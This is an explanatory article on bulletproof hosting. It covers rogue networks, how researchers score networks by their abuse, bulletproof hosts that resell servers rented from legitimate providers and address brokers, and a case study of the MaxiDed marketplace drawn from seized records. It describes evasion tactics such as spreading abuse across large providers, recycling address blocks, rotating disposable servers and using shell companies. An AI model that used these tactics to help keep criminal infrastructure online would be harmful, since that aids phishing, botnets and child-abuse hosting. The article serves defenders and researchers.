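# Bulletproof hosting resold from inside legitimate cloud and hosting providers

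## What bulletproof hosting is and why single rogue networks failed

Bulletproof hosting is the rental of servers with a promise to keep customers online despite complaints about their activity. The customers run phishing pages, pirate film sites, leak sites where ransomware gangs publish stolen files, and command servers that control botnets (networks of computers that criminals have infected). An ordinary hosting company that finds such a customer will usually remove them, but a bulletproof host knows roughly what the customer is doing and helps them stay online anyway. The early operators ran their own networks. Many of their successors rent servers from ordinary hosting and cloud companies and resell them, because of how the older networks failed.

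*Bulletproof Defense* defines a bulletproof host as a provider that "knowingly and intentionally markets and leases" infrastructure to cybercriminals. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this guidance in November 2025 with eight partners, including the National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cyber security centres of five other countries. The word "knowingly" matters because any host of some size has criminals among its customers. Outsiders cannot inspect a host's intentions, so they judge it by its conduct. Bulletproof hosts do not deal in good faith with subpoenas, court orders or victims' complaints, and some demand many documents before they will consider a takedown request. Others, according to Trend Micro's *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting*, warn customers about complaints, which gives them time to adapt.

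CISA and its partners add that these hosts "increasingly" resell infrastructure they have leased or stolen from legitimate hosting providers, data centres, internet service providers and cloud companies, which may not know whom they are serving. CISA and its partners give no figure for the increase.

Customers pay mostly for the host's tolerance, and the prices reflect it. Alrwais, Liao and colleagues shopped among these services around 2016 for their paper *Under the Shadow of Sunshine*. A typical virtual server (a slice of a physical machine) for pirated content or dubious investment schemes cost about $10 a month, while one that allowed botnets averaged $250. For $650, a seller offered a dedicated machine with protection against Spamhaus, a nonprofit that tracks spammers and publishes lists of their addresses. Hardly any seller accepted child abuse material or terrorist content.

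### Addresses, networks and complaints

Every server on the internet needs an IP address, and addresses are grouped into contiguous ranges called address blocks. The number after the slash in a block's name gives its size. A /24 holds 256 addresses, and lowering the number by one doubles the size, so a /22 holds 1,024 and a /20 holds 4,096. Five regional registries hand out large blocks to providers. A provider can split its block and assign a piece, called a sub-allocation, to a customer. WHOIS, the registries' public directory, lists who holds each block, though the provider decides whether a sub-allocation gets a separate entry.

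An autonomous system (AS) is a network under one operator, with its own number, that announces to other networks which addresses they can reach through it. Small ASes cannot reach the whole internet on their own, so they pay an upstream provider, a better-connected network, to carry their traffic. If all of an AS's upstream providers stop carrying its traffic, its servers keep running but nobody can reach them.

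A complaint follows the same chain. Someone at a bank, for example, finds a phishing page, looks up its address in WHOIS to see which company holds the block, and writes to that company's abuse desk. The company then warns the customer or switches off the server. This often works. *FIRE*, a 2009 study by Stone-Gross, Kruegel and colleagues, timed how long malicious servers stayed up and found that the vast majority of networks removed them in less than ten days. In 361 ASes the average was longer, and some servers stayed up through more than a year of monitoring.

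If the hosting company does nothing, the complainant can go to its upstream provider, which can disconnect the whole company. Blocklists need no cooperation from anyone in the chain. Their publishers list addresses, address blocks or entire ASes, and mail servers and firewalls elsewhere refuse traffic from anything listed.

### One operator, one network

In the older model, a single operator had its own address blocks, its own autonomous system (AS) and sometimes its own data centre. The Russian Business Network, which pioneered the trade, hosted scams and malware from St Petersburg. It shut down there after press exposure in late 2007, but Stone-Gross and colleagues report that it resumed in other networks. McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, housed the command servers of several of the biggest spam botnets until its two upstream providers cut it off in November 2008. CyberBunker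 sold hosting from a decommissioned NATO bunker in Germany from 2013 until September 2019, when 600 police officers seized the site.

The McColo case shows that upstream providers could cut off a rogue network. Brian Krebs, a *Washington Post* reporter, spent four months collecting evidence from security companies and took it to McColo's two upstream providers. According to Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now*, one of them, Hurricane Electric, told him that it had ended all its connections to McColo "within the hour". *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo* (Claburn, 2008) reported 11.9 spam messages a second over the following day, down about 60% from 30.1 the month before. McColo soon found a bandwidth reseller that linked it to the Telia network, and its botnets began sending spam again. According to Spamhaus, Telia cancelled the route after a few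 hours.

A rogue network of this kind was easy to block because its addresses were easy to list. CyberBunker's known address space consisted of three blocks, totaling 2,304 addresses. *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021), a study of its domains and traffic, found 1,159 domains on 207 of those addresses, including 372 on a single address. A firewall administrator could block the entire space with three rules and lose nothing of value. Spamhaus had been compiling a list for this purpose, Don't Route Or Peer, of networks it judged to be wholly controlled by professional spammers. Blocking an entire network also closed off the easiest way around a block, which was to move a customer to the next address in the same range.

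### Scoring networks by their abuse

Lists like that took manual work, and researchers set out to automate it. Stone-Gross and colleagues built FIRE to tell rogue networks from unlucky ones by how long abuse lasted. Each day it checked three groups of servers: botnet command servers, phishing pages, and servers that feed malware to visitors of booby-trapped web pages. It ignored phishing pages that had been up for less than three days and command servers up for less than four, since most of those sat on hacked machines whose owners soon cleaned them. It then counted what remained in each AS and discounted the count for size:

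score = 2^(−s/4) × (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

The three n's are the counts of long-lived bad addresses, and s is the number of /20 blocks that the AS announces. An AS with 16 such blocks (65,536 addresses) has its count divided by 16. Without this adjustment, the largest networks would top every ranking because of their size.

On 1 June 2009 FIRE found 417 ASes with at least one long-lived bad server. Other people's lists or security blogs provided some confirmation for each of the ten worst. But the study had no independent record of which networks were really criminal, and its top ten included LeaseWeb and OVH, commercial hosts with a broad legitimate business. A high score showed that abuse persisted in a network, but not whether the operator was complicit or just careless.

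*BGP Ranking* (2013), from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), used a simpler ratio. It divided the number of an AS's blocklisted addresses, with a weight for each list, by the number of addresses the AS announced, and did this for more than 10,000 ASes a day.

Both methods work only after abuse has happened. *ASwatch* (Konte, Perdisci and Feamster, 2015) uses routing behaviour instead. It is based on the idea that rogue networks announce routes for short periods and keep changing upstream providers, because upstream providers keep dropping them. ASwatch caught up to 93% of known malicious ASes while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Over nearly three years it detected about 72% of the malicious ASes visible in that time, against 34% for BGP Ranking. CIRCL's *BGP Ranking used as key evaluation reference in an international academic paper* (2015) also reports this comparison.

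The labelled set behind ASwatch held only 15 malicious networks by Alrwais and colleagues' count, so detecting one more or one fewer would change the detection rate by almost seven points. At a 5% false positive rate, ASwatch would flag about 2,100 innocent networks among the roughly 42,000 ASes in BGP Ranking's data. Konte and colleagues offered their system as a complement to other defences, which seems the right use for it.

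A method that detects rogue networks by their routing changes would also have missed CyberBunker. *CyberBunker 2.0* examined archived routing tables from June 2013 to the raid and found the same upstream providers throughout. A rogue network with tolerant upstream providers could last for years, and this one ended only when police raided its building.

### Why the same abuse disappears in a larger network

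All of these defences except the routing approach relied on bad addresses making up a large part of the network that held them. A host's 300 abusive addresses would be 30% of a rogue network with 1,000 addresses, but only 0.3% of an ordinary provider's 100,000, even if the same customers were doing the same harm.

BGP Ranking's ratio is a hundred times lower for the large network than for the small one, and FIRE's published formula cuts the score by a factor of about 66, from about 288 to about 4.4. FIRE also filters by time, so it never counts phishing pages and command servers that a host moves every couple of days. Blocking the rogue network cuts off 700 other addresses, most of them the same operator's, while blocking the ordinary provider cuts off 99,700 others, including those of uninvolved shops, clinics and mail servers.

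CISA and its partners say cybercriminals deliberately spread their bulletproof infrastructure over several ASes so that it forms only a small part of each. Alrwais and colleagues had already found that rogue networks held few of the addresses on a commercial blocklist. Of about 30,000 addresses flagged over three days in July 2016, only 50 (0.17%) were in ASes that BGP Ranking scored as badly as its worst hundred.

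Anyone who blocked the worst networks outright that week would have stopped almost none of the addresses on the list. The other 99.83% did not necessarily belong to customers of bulletproof hosts. Blocklists include many hacked machines at honest companies, and a middling rogue network would have counted as legitimate by this measure.

### What the hosts gave up

Some operators kept their own networks and made them disposable. In February and March 2025, the French security company Intrinsec traced a surge of attacks to several ASes with only a few address blocks each. According to its report *BtHoster* (2025), some of these were new names for one known bulletproof host that wanted to shed its reputation. CISA and its partners report that getting a new AS number takes two to five business days. The host then moves its old address ranges to the new number, and any filter based on the old one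 stops working.

Such networks still need someone to carry their traffic. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* identifies more than a dozen suspect hosts, some under sanctions and some openly bulletproof, that used aurologic for upstream connectivity. Blocking whole networks also still works on them. Interisle's *DROP These Hosting Networks Before They Get the Drop on You* counts 42 ASes that appear both in its own abuse data and on Spamhaus's current list of ASes to block. So single rogue networks still exist, but they are smaller and shorter-lived than McColo or CyberBunker were.

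Other bulletproof hosts gave up owning a network. They became resellers at ordinary, often cheaper, hosting companies and put their customers on servers rented there, which is known as agile bulletproof hosting. Alrwais and colleagues point out that this is "not truly" bulletproof. The hosting company can switch off a server at any time, and the bulletproof host will sooner or later have to move the customer to a new address, so it can't offer the permanence that CyberBunker advertised.

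In exchange, the bulletproof host benefits from the provider's reputation, and blocking the provider's entire network would cut off too many of its other customers. The host can also move quickly, dropping any server that draws attention and renting another. These moves matter little to a phishing page that only needs to stay up for a weekend, but they are a serious drawback for a forum or marketplace that wants to keep one address for years, unless the host puts relays in front of the real server and rotates those.

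Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes what happened to one rotating service after it lost its operator. The threat-intelligence company had been tracking yalishanda, a veteran host whose front servers in April 2026 used 179 addresses at 19 hosting providers and relayed traffic for 2,240 customer domains. Late that month he vanished from the criminal forums, and a Russian court record showed that a Moscow court had put him under house arrest. In June, 1,156 of the domains were still answering from addresses that Intel 471 knew to be his. That was 52% of the original 2,240, or about 80% of the 1,439 domains still active by then. Intel 471's summary gives only the 80% figure. The company leaves open whether an associate had taken over or the customers' servers were still running with nobody in charge.

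## Renting address blocks through reseller programmes

Many hosting companies, cloud platforms and internet service providers run reseller programmes, which let people sell hosting without owning servers. Resellers rent capacity in bulk at a discount and rent it out in smaller pieces under their own names. A web designer can host a few dozen clients' sites this way, and most small resellers are run by one or a few people. A bulletproof host can join on the same terms.

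### Signing up

In 2016 Alrwais and colleagues applied to two reseller programmes as a made-up hosting company, with an invented owner and address, to see what the providers would check. ColoCrossing and Voxility both gave them a server within days. One confirmed the phone number by text message, and the other wanted a call with a representative, who mostly gave a sales pitch. A made-up company could evidently get into these programmes, but two providers, both at the cheaper end of the market, are too few to show how common such light checks were.

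ColoCrossing charged $79 a month for a server in the United States with a /29 (a block of eight addresses), and Voxility charged $215 for one in Europe with a /28 (sixteen addresses). For another $15 a month, the researchers subscribed their company to WHMCS, a popular program that handles a hosting company's sign-ups, bills, server set-up and support requests. They also came across a bulletproof host that used WHMCS for its shop. A single botnet customer paying the usual $250 would have more than covered the $94 monthly cost of the American server and WHMCS.

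Both providers then entered the researchers' blocks in WHOIS as sub-allocations. The American record showed the address range, the AS that announced it, the reseller's organisation and a registration date of 2 May 2016. Voxility created a second organisation entry with the same details, so the directory listed the invented company as two organisations. The holders of suspicious blocks that the study's classifier picked out also had multiple entries, eight each on average, which makes it harder to blocklist a reseller by name.

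Many lower-end providers had also largely left their resellers to answer abuse complaints. This is sensible when the reseller is honest, since it knows its customers and the provider doesn't, but a complaint about a phishing page hosted through a bulletproof reseller goes to the same person who rented out the space for it.

The WHOIS entry helps defenders by separating the reseller's addresses from the provider's others. A blocklist can then cover just eight addresses, or the 130 in an average European sub-allocation, without blocking the rest of the provider.

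### Where the blocklisted addresses were

Alrwais and colleagues then examined how much abuse came from blocks like theirs. They used WHOIS to find who held each of the roughly 30,000 blocklisted addresses from July 2016, only 50 of which were in rogue networks. The providers themselves managed the space around 19.7% of the addresses, and the other 80.3% were in sub-allocations. Clients of the providers held 43% of those sub-allocations, while the rest had only the provider's contact details. If clients also held 43% of the addresses in sub-allocations, about a third of all the blocklisted addresses were in blocks held by clients.

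The researchers' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the abuse of ordinary providers through client-held blocks is pervasive. A client can be an office with one infected computer as easily as a reseller, and the researchers themselves say that many of the holders they traced were businesses and private customers. They also don't report how many ordinary addresses lie in sub-allocations, so the 80.3% has no baseline.

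The paper's registry counts allow a rough comparison for the other percentage. On an average day the five registries listed about 8.3 million sub-allocations, and about 70% had a holder other than the provider. By that measure, client-held blocks were less common on the blocklist than in the registries. The comparison may mix blocks with addresses, and many client-held blocks are tiny, but it gives no sign that clients' blocks were unusually likely to be blocklisted.

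In a second check, the researchers used Spamhaus's hand-compiled list of address ranges under criminal control. They matched 95 ranges from it to 164 blocks in WHOIS. All 164 belonged to legitimate providers, and clients held 73.7% of them, or about 121. This is better evidence that criminals rent whole blocks, because Spamhaus had already judged who controlled each range. But the list contained only 101 ranges over nine months.

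### What the researchers bought

The researchers also approached sellers directly, and between November 2015 and September 2016 they obtained addresses from 14 bulletproof services, two of which turned out to have the same owner. They found most of the services through advertisements on criminal forums. One came from Spamhaus's register of known spam operations, where 10 of the 110 listed ran bulletproof hosting.

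To avoid giving money to criminals, the researchers first asked for free test addresses and generally paid only when a seller offered none. Two services supplied only test addresses, and the other 12 cost $1,155 in total. The cheapest purchase was a $12 account for pirated content, and the most expensive was a $350 virtual server for botnets whose address rotated constantly. One Russian host asked the buyers why they spoke no Russian, decided that they were security researchers, and returned their bitcoin payment within minutes of accepting it.

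The purchases yielded 37 addresses, which led to 21 sub-allocations. One of these blocks belonged to Amazon. Many of the addresses were in rogue networks or in space that a provider held directly, but the paper does not give separate counts. So the sellers were using rented blocks alongside older arrangements. The blocklist test, with its 50 addresses in rogue networks, gave no reason to expect this.

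The researchers used the purchases only to test their classifier. They did not treat the 21 blocks as malicious because they had bought a single address in most of them, and anyone could have been using the other addresses, as Amazon's block shows.

### Blocks that change hands

A provider whose addresses land on blocklists can take a block back from one customer and give it to another. If the new customer is honest, the listings may lapse. To measure this turnover, Alrwais and colleagues compared WHOIS records taken every ten days from December 2015 to August 2016 and calculated a recycling rate for each network:

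recycling rate = (blocks added + blocks dropped) / total blocks

A provider with 200 blocks that adds eight and drops six between two records has a rate of 14/200, or 7%. The researchers averaged the rate over 25 records.

The measure was intended to allow for ordinary business growth, but the formula doesn't. A provider that added 14 blocks for new customers and dropped none would also score 7%.

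IST-AS, a data centre network, had the highest rate, at 19.7%, and the blocks it dropped had lasted 45 days on average. Black Lotus was next, at 10%, but its dropped blocks had lasted 500 days, so it does not appear to have been dropping them quickly to escape blocklists.

Across the study, blocks recycled by data centres lasted 121 days, against 630 days for those recycled by internet service providers. (The paper also gives 120 days as the average over all networks, which is hard to reconcile with those two figures.) Ordinary customer turnover explains part of the gap, because a business that rents a server for one project leaves sooner than an office with a broadband line. But Alrwais and colleagues noticed that data centres with high recycling rates were moving blocks among a few holders, which ordinary turnover would not produce. Their classifier needed 130 days on average to flag a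 block, so a typical recycled block at a data centre had already been recycled by then.

Arnold (2026), in the Spamhaus article *Bulletproof Hosting*, reports that some companies that lease out addresses deliberately give blocklisted ranges to new customers who know nothing of their history. The companies apparently do this to force Spamhaus to lift the listing, since it now hurts an innocent customer.

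### Negligent and complicit providers

A negligent provider rents to bulletproof resellers because it checks too little or doesn't read complaints, while a complicit one knows what the reseller does and helps. The two can look alike from outside because both leave complaints unanswered and the servers online.

Alrwais and colleagues treat frequent recycling as a sign of complicity, since it takes effort. Other providers, at the opposite extreme, seemed to make no effort to hide anything. The classifier flagged about half of the sub-allocations of PEG TECH, a US data centre company, and 38% of VPSQuan's, and both companies had recycling rates of zero. The researchers also found many online reports that PEG TECH ignored complaints. They say the same of Psychz Networks and put its recycling rate at zero, although their own table gives 0.36%. These findings do not show what anyone at the companies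 knew in 2016.

Raw counts are even less informative. AT&T had 785 flagged sub-allocations, more than VPSQuan's 413, but they made up 0.06% of AT&T's total. Intel 471 found 29 of yalishanda's front servers at one Russian provider, Sprinthost, and one each at some others. A provider that rented out one server in such a scheme has had little chance to notice it.

Alrwais and colleagues looked most closely at ColoCrossing, which had a recycling rate of 3.5%. They found it moving blocks among several hosting brands, some with their own ASes. When they ordered a reseller package from one brand, Hudson Valley Host, the invoice named ColoCrossing's parent company, Velocity Servers. Two more brands, ServerMania and Chicago VPS, shared a contact email with Hudson Valley Host. Spreading blocks across so many brands kept the group's reputation scores from looking bad, and the classifier flagged only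 44 of ColoCrossing's roughly 7,000 sub-allocations. In a footnote, they say it is "unclear" whether the company meant to evade such scores or had a harmless reason.

A host's internal records can answer questions that outside measurement can't, but researchers rarely get them. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) is based on a Dutch host's mailboxes, which investigators copied in a 2020 raid. The host, which had a reputation for abuse, received 1.3 million abuse reports over nine years and sent its clients just over 9,000 notifications. It tended to pass on reports about child abuse material and spam, but mostly neglected those about copyright and port scanning (probing other machines for open services). It also acted on blocklistings, threats to its connectivity and police inquiries, because they could hurt its business.

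Two complainants could therefore have disagreed about whether this host was responsive or bulletproof. The company ran its own data centre, so its case is only indirect evidence about providers that lease to resellers. But Bijmans and colleagues point out that a study done from outside can't show whether a provider knowingly helped, and this applies to both kinds of provider and to the study by Alrwais and colleagues.

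Arnold's working test for telling legitimate companies from rogue ones is how they respond when Spamhaus lists their addresses. Legitimate companies answer quickly, explain how the customer got in and say what they have changed. Rogue ones stall, issue narrow denials, or reply only after the customer has left. The test is sensible, but it comes from Spamhaus itself, and Arnold does not say how often it has proved right.

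The Dutch justice ministry's *Verkenning aanpak bad hosting* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2025) separates bulletproof hosts from "bad" hosts, which are unaware of the crime on their servers and take very few precautions. The difference affects who is liable. EU law exempts a host from liability for what customers store if it doesn't know about the illegal material and acts promptly once it does. A host that deliberately works with a customer to break the law loses that exemption. Judges have to decide case by case whether a merely careless host keeps it.

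Proof of knowledge is even more urgent under Dutch criminal law, which protects a host from prosecution as an intermediary if it obeys an official removal order. A malicious host that receives an order can take the material down and claim that protection, so before sending one, prosecutors need evidence that the host actively helped. In February 2025, the Rotterdam district court found that the defendants had supplied servers and addresses for a Mirai botnet. It convicted an intermediary without a prior removal order because he clearly knew what was running on his network.

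### Vetting in 2025 and 2026

Bulletproof hosts continued to benefit from weak customer checks after 2016. Between September and the third week of December 2019, Spamhaus identified 4,117 botnet command servers, and 3,620 of them (88%) belonged to one bulletproof host. The host rented cheap virtual servers from many providers, most of them Russian, that vetted customers poorly or not at all.

Arnold (2025) reports in *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* that by November 2025 most of the bulletproof hosts Spamhaus tracked were getting their components through reseller schemes, and he calls poor vetting of those schemes central to the model. He describes one defunct host in the Netherlands that owned some of its servers and kept them in somebody else's data centre. It bought connectivity through the data centre's reseller service, leased addresses from several brokers and operated behind a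 US shell company with anonymous directors.

Address brokers, which rent or sell address space, have grown because the registries have long waiting lists for IPv4, the older and scarcer kind of address that most hosting still needs. When one broker ends a lease, a bulletproof host can rent from another. Some brokers also keep poor registry records, so WHOIS may show neither the customer nor the broker. This weakens the 2016 approach of Alrwais and colleagues, who assumed that providers would register resellers' blocks correctly and found that many abused providers did.

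Arnold writes in the same article that some brokers have tightened their checks considerably after waves of fraudulent sign-ups. His 2026 article adds that larger brokers and carriers are more likely to vet customers well. Major carriers still occasionally take on bulletproof hosts, mostly through poorly secured reseller schemes. Neither article gives acceptance or refusal rates to compare with the two quick acceptances of 2016.

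Some hosts now publish their checks. Netrouting, for example, says it compares customers' names with EU and US sanctions lists when they open an account and again at every order and payment. It also compares the billing country with the countries of the card and the connection, and a person reviews any mismatch. Sanctions screening would have missed the invented reseller of 2016, which was on no list, but the country comparison and human review would have had a better chance of catching it.

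In non-binding guidance, CISA and its partners recommend that internet service providers go further by collecting proof of identity and company details and taking a one-cent payment to confirm a bank account. They also suggest requiring the customer to send a verification code to the provider, because bulletproof hosts cycle through phone numbers and mailboxes that can only receive messages. The text message check that one provider accepted in 2016 tested only whether a number could receive them.

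The Netherlands, which has a large hosting industry, also relies mainly on voluntary checks. The Dutch code of conduct against abuse, which the hosting company Tilaa publishes on its site, asks providers to verify customers so they can be identified, but only signatories commit to this. EU sanctions law, however, requires every host to check whether a customer is on the sanctions list. Shell companies can also pass superficial checks. Arnold's 2025 article reports a rise in shell companies registered in the United Kingdom and the United States, which draw less suspicion than those from offshore havens.

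The ministry is considering requiring customers to make their first payment by ordinary bank transfer, which would rule out anonymous rental and, indirectly, a first payment in cryptocurrency. It expects the rule to make resellers more visible. The transfer would identify the provider's direct customer, but that customer can sell to another reseller, who can resell again, and the provider doesn't see those later payments. The ministry notes that investigators may need to trace them too.

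## MaxiDed, a marketplace for disposable servers

MaxiDed was a bulletproof host that rented out servers belonging to hundreds of hosting companies, so its records include some of the later payments that those companies can't see. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs more than seven years of its trade from the database that Dutch investigators seized. Two of the seven researchers worked for the Dutch police's high-tech crime unit, which had taken the site offline.

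### The seized records

MaxiDed was legally based in Dominica, in the Caribbean. Its domain dated from 2008, and archived copies of the site suggest that it was an ordinary small host until 2011, when it began to advertise that it allowed certain kinds of abuse. It had no AS or address blocks of its own, so all its customers' addresses came from other companies.

On 15 May 2018 Dutch police seized about ten servers from MaxiDed and from DepFile, a file-sharing site with the same owner. According to Cybercrime Info's *Nederlandse Politie haalt groot kinderpornonetwerk uit de lucht*, they first copied the customer files and planned to pass foreign customers' details to Europol. Thai police arrested a Moldovan man whom the Dutch police described as the owner of both businesses. According to most accounts, a second Moldovan, the administrator, was arrested in Bulgaria, but the Bangkok Post's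 *Moldovan arrested for running underage porn site* places that arrest in Moldova. In *MaxiDed take down*, the Dutch National Police accused the company of renting out servers that criminals used for spam and for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. In a separate notice, they said DepFile's users shared child abuse material.

The investigators restored MaxiDed's database, which covered January 2011 to May 2018 and held 66,886 orders, 26,562 support tickets and just over 64,000 incoming and outgoing payments. Criminals can falsify their books, so Noroozian and colleagues compared the database with outside evidence. The best check was a police wiretap on the company's main server, which ran for over two years and matched the seized data. Every package on archived copies of the web shop from 2015 to 2018 was also in the database. The researchers also checked the prices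 of more than 50 packages on the original providers' websites, and MaxiDed had recorded them correctly.

The payment check was less convincing. Police had obtained ten days of records for one account at WebMoney, an online payment service, and these matched only 17 of MaxiDed's 31 entries. The researchers do not explain the other 14. They also found that about 3% of server orders pointed to packages missing from the catalogue, and that there were no payments for 135 days in 2011. Most of the errors date from 2011 and 2012, so the figures for later years, when MaxiDed was busiest, are more dependable.

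### How each party passed on its risk

Fourteen outside merchants listed servers on MaxiDed's marketplace and supplied almost everything sold there for abusive use. MaxiDed itself listed only 29 packages (server offers with a set configuration and price) that openly allowed abuse.

A merchant typically copied offers from the retail or auction pages of an ordinary hosting company, raised the price and listed them on MaxiDed. Some merchants had a reseller account with a hosting company, which let them import its offers automatically. For each package, the merchant ticked boxes for the kinds of abuse it would allow. The customer put money into an account on the site and paid the whole rent in advance, and the merchant then rented the server from the hosting company. MaxiDed kept 20% of the sale and sent the rest to the merchant, who had to pay the hosting company from that share.

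The hosting company received the complaints and had its addresses blocklisted. It usually had no reason to suspect it was dealing with a reseller, because most merchants rented servers as retail customers. The checks in a provider's reseller programme would have missed these merchants, and most of their servers had no separate WHOIS entry.

The merchant risked losing its account with the hosting company, but it could limit the damage by using many companies. It had no money tied up in unsold servers, and MaxiDed found the customers and collected their payments. In return, MaxiDed no longer had to deal with hosting companies over abusive servers. But it still had a public website, advertised what it allowed and handled the customers' money, which made it the easiest party for police to find.

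Customers took the risk that a provider would end the rental early. MaxiDed gave no refunds for unused days, and help such as reinstalling a server after a takedown cost extra. Customers didn't know that merchants existed, so they could not compare merchants' records.

Noroozian and colleagues suggest that "agile abuse enabler" would be a better name for this business than "bulletproof host". MaxiDed got some customers back online after complaints, but customers were mostly responsible for staying online themselves, which they did by treating the servers as disposable.

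### More offers than buyers

Over seven years the marketplace listed 56,113 packages, of which 14,931 explicitly allowed some kind of abuse. Customers bought only 3,066 of these (about 20%), some of them more than once, for a total of 9,439 orders. The researchers conclude that a shortage of servers did not limit the business.

The 20% figure is weak evidence for this, because an unsold package was only a listing that the merchant had copied from another company's site and paid nothing to keep up. Customers bought just 5% of the packages that did not allow abuse. The servers that customers rented are better evidence. Noroozian and colleagues plotted when each high-risk server from one leading merchant was running and found that at least one was always running.

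The number of listings is a poor guide to MaxiDed's size, because it cost merchants little to list an offer. When police closed it, MaxiDed had 2,921 abuse-tolerant packages on offer, compared with 3 to 55 at each of five other bulletproof hosts that Alrwais and colleagues had studied. It was surely a large host, but the low cost of listing explains part of that gap. At its peak it had 1,620 servers running, including those that did not allow abuse. Its database contained 308,396 registered users, most of them apparently fake accounts created in three bursts. Only 6,782 users ever bought a server, and 66% of them bought at least one that allowed abuse.

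Two merchants offered 89% of the abuse-tolerant packages and made 70% of the sales of those packages. The paper's closing discussion gives the two merchants' share of sales as 94%, but elsewhere in the paper that is the combined share of five sellers. Three of the 14 merchants received no payment, and most of the others earned little.

To find out whose servers these were, the researchers used historical WHOIS data to look up who held the IP addresses that customers had received from five sellers, including MaxiDed. They found 394 upstream providers. Fifteen of these hosted half of the abuse-tolerant servers sold, and 57 hosted 80%. By a rough calculation, the top 15 averaged about 300 abusive servers each over seven years, and the other 379 averaged about a dozen.

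The top 15 providers hosted half the servers, which makes them a plausible target for pressure, but no provider seems to have been irreplaceable. The two largest merchants had only five of the 15 in common and together rented from hundreds of others. The researchers think that one merchant left providers as dealing with them became more costly, perhaps because of complaints. They inferred this from the dates on which its servers were running and could not confirm the reason.

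### Prices, lease lengths and early shutdowns

Permission to abuse a server did not cost much extra. The median virtual server that allowed abuse cost $35 a month, against $25 for one that didn't, a markup of 40%. For dedicated servers, the medians were $146 and $95, a markup of 54%. Both markups are much smaller than the $250 botnet servers of 2016 would suggest.

However, the two sets of prices do not cover the same services. When a researcher asked in MaxiDed's live chat for a server to host malware and control a botnet, the operator said the public list did not include such uses and offered dedicated servers at over $100. The published prices therefore leave out the kind of hosting that Alrwais and colleagues found most expensive. The comparison also matches servers only by type, so some of the markup may reflect better hardware.

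The differences are larger when packages are grouped by the riskiest activity they allowed. The table gives figures from Noroozian and colleagues. Prices cover all listed packages, while the other columns cover servers that customers rented. Days lost are the paid days remaining when a server went down early.

| Riskiest activity allowed | Median price per month | Median lease | Leases ended early | Median days lost |
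|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 91 days | 15.69% | 10 |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated software, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18.23% | 23 |
| Chained VPNs, servers for round-the-clock file sharing | $55 | 90 days | 23.04% | 28 |
| Gambling, link spam, counterfeit pharmacies, ignoring copyright notices | $108 | 61 days | 19.59% | 13 |
| Scanning the internet for open services | $164 | 46 days | 15.41% | 3 |
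| Forging the source address of traffic | $174 | 31 days | 19.15% | 6 |

Forged source addresses are mainly useful for denial-of-service attacks, which draw complaints quickly. Customers in this group paid the most and took the shortest leases. Their expected loss from an early shutdown was small:

expected days lost = 0.1915 × 6 ≈ 1.15 days per lease

At $174 for 31 days, a day cost about $5.61, so 1.15 days came to about $6, or less than 4% of the rent.

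This calculation treats medians as means. A few customers may have lost nearly a whole lease, which would raise the mean above the median of six days. But even if every early shutdown had come on the first day, customers would have lost an average of 19.15% of their rent, or about $33. Neither this upper limit nor the original estimate includes the work of setting up a new server, or the fees MaxiDed sometimes charged for restoring an old one, which came to $300 in one case.

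Short leases kept the loss low. A customer whose server goes down on day 20 loses 11 days of a 31-day lease but 71 days of a 91-day one. Customers who rented servers for VPNs and file sharing usually took 90-day leases, and their expected loss was about 6.5 days, or 7% of the rent, almost twice the riskiest group's share. They had less reason to care about the loss because they paid much less per day.

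Per day of rental, the riskiest servers were shut down early between three and four times as often as the ordinary ones, although the overall rates in the table are similar. About 19% of the riskiest leases ended early within a median of 31 days, compared with about 16% of the ordinary ones within a median of 91 days.

Noroozian and colleagues attribute all early endings to abuse complaints, but this is less certain for the ordinary servers. Some customers abused those too, according to the support tickets, but others may have lost a server for unrelated reasons. If so, the table also overstates how many shutdowns complaints caused in the other groups.

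Over the whole period, providers ended 2,656 of 14,256 rentals (about 19%) early. The other 81%, including 5,117 that customers extended, lasted at least as long as the customer had paid for, so most abusive customers never had to rely on the host's promise to protect them.

### What the marketplace earned

MaxiDed took in about $3.4 million over seven years and paid about $3.11 million to merchants and hosting companies, which left roughly $280,000. That had to cover staff, offices and equipment, for which the database has no figures. The company made $278,266 in 2013, its best year, and only $7,111 in 2016. It then lost about $306,000 in 2017 and $185,000 in the first months of 2018.

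The $3.4 million overstates what people spent on abusive hosting. MaxiDed also resold servers it chose itself, and 99% of the $1.53 million it paid hosting companies for them went to servers that did not allow abuse. So nearly half of its spending had little to do with bulletproof hosting.

DepFile earned far more, with a profit of about $4.4 million. Thai police put its income at about $3.8 million a year from subscriptions of $19.95 a month, according to The Nation Thailand's *Moldovian arrested in crackdown on child porn website* (2018). That roughly agrees with the $4.0 million recorded in the database for 2017.

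DepFile rented servers through MaxiDed under a customer account that never paid its bills and eventually owed $399,123. If MaxiDed charged merchants its 20% fee throughout, the $1.59 million it paid them implies fees of about $397,000, slightly less than DepFile owed. Without the debt, MaxiDed's profit would have been about $680,000, still modest for seven years' work. The researchers speculate that the owners valued MaxiDed mainly as a cheap source of servers for DepFile.

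### Would higher costs or a seizure have worked?

Noroozian and colleagues looked for weak points in MaxiDed's business and found few that outsiders could have used. Hosting companies were too easy to replace, and outsiders could not identify the two big merchants. Payments had once been a more promising target, since WebMoney accounted for 44% of revenue. But PayPal became harder to use in 2015, and MaxiDed dropped it in early 2018. By then Bitcoin had brought in 39% of the seven-year total, and the company had just added eight more cryptocurrencies.

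Outgoing payments were more concentrated. MaxiDed paid its merchants only through WebMoney and ePayments, even after customers had moved to cryptocurrency. The researchers do not discuss this as a weak point. Blocking those accounts would have disrupted payouts only temporarily, because MaxiDed already held bitcoin and had just 11 merchants to pay.

The researchers saw two remaining options. One was to raise the company's costs, because its profits were so thin that a small increase might make it unsustainable. A 9% rise would have wiped out the $280,000 profit. But the company lost more than that in 2017 alone and stayed open. DepFile made about $1.16 million that year, so the owners could afford the loss and had a reason to keep the servers available. Higher costs might do more damage to a host without a profitable sister business.

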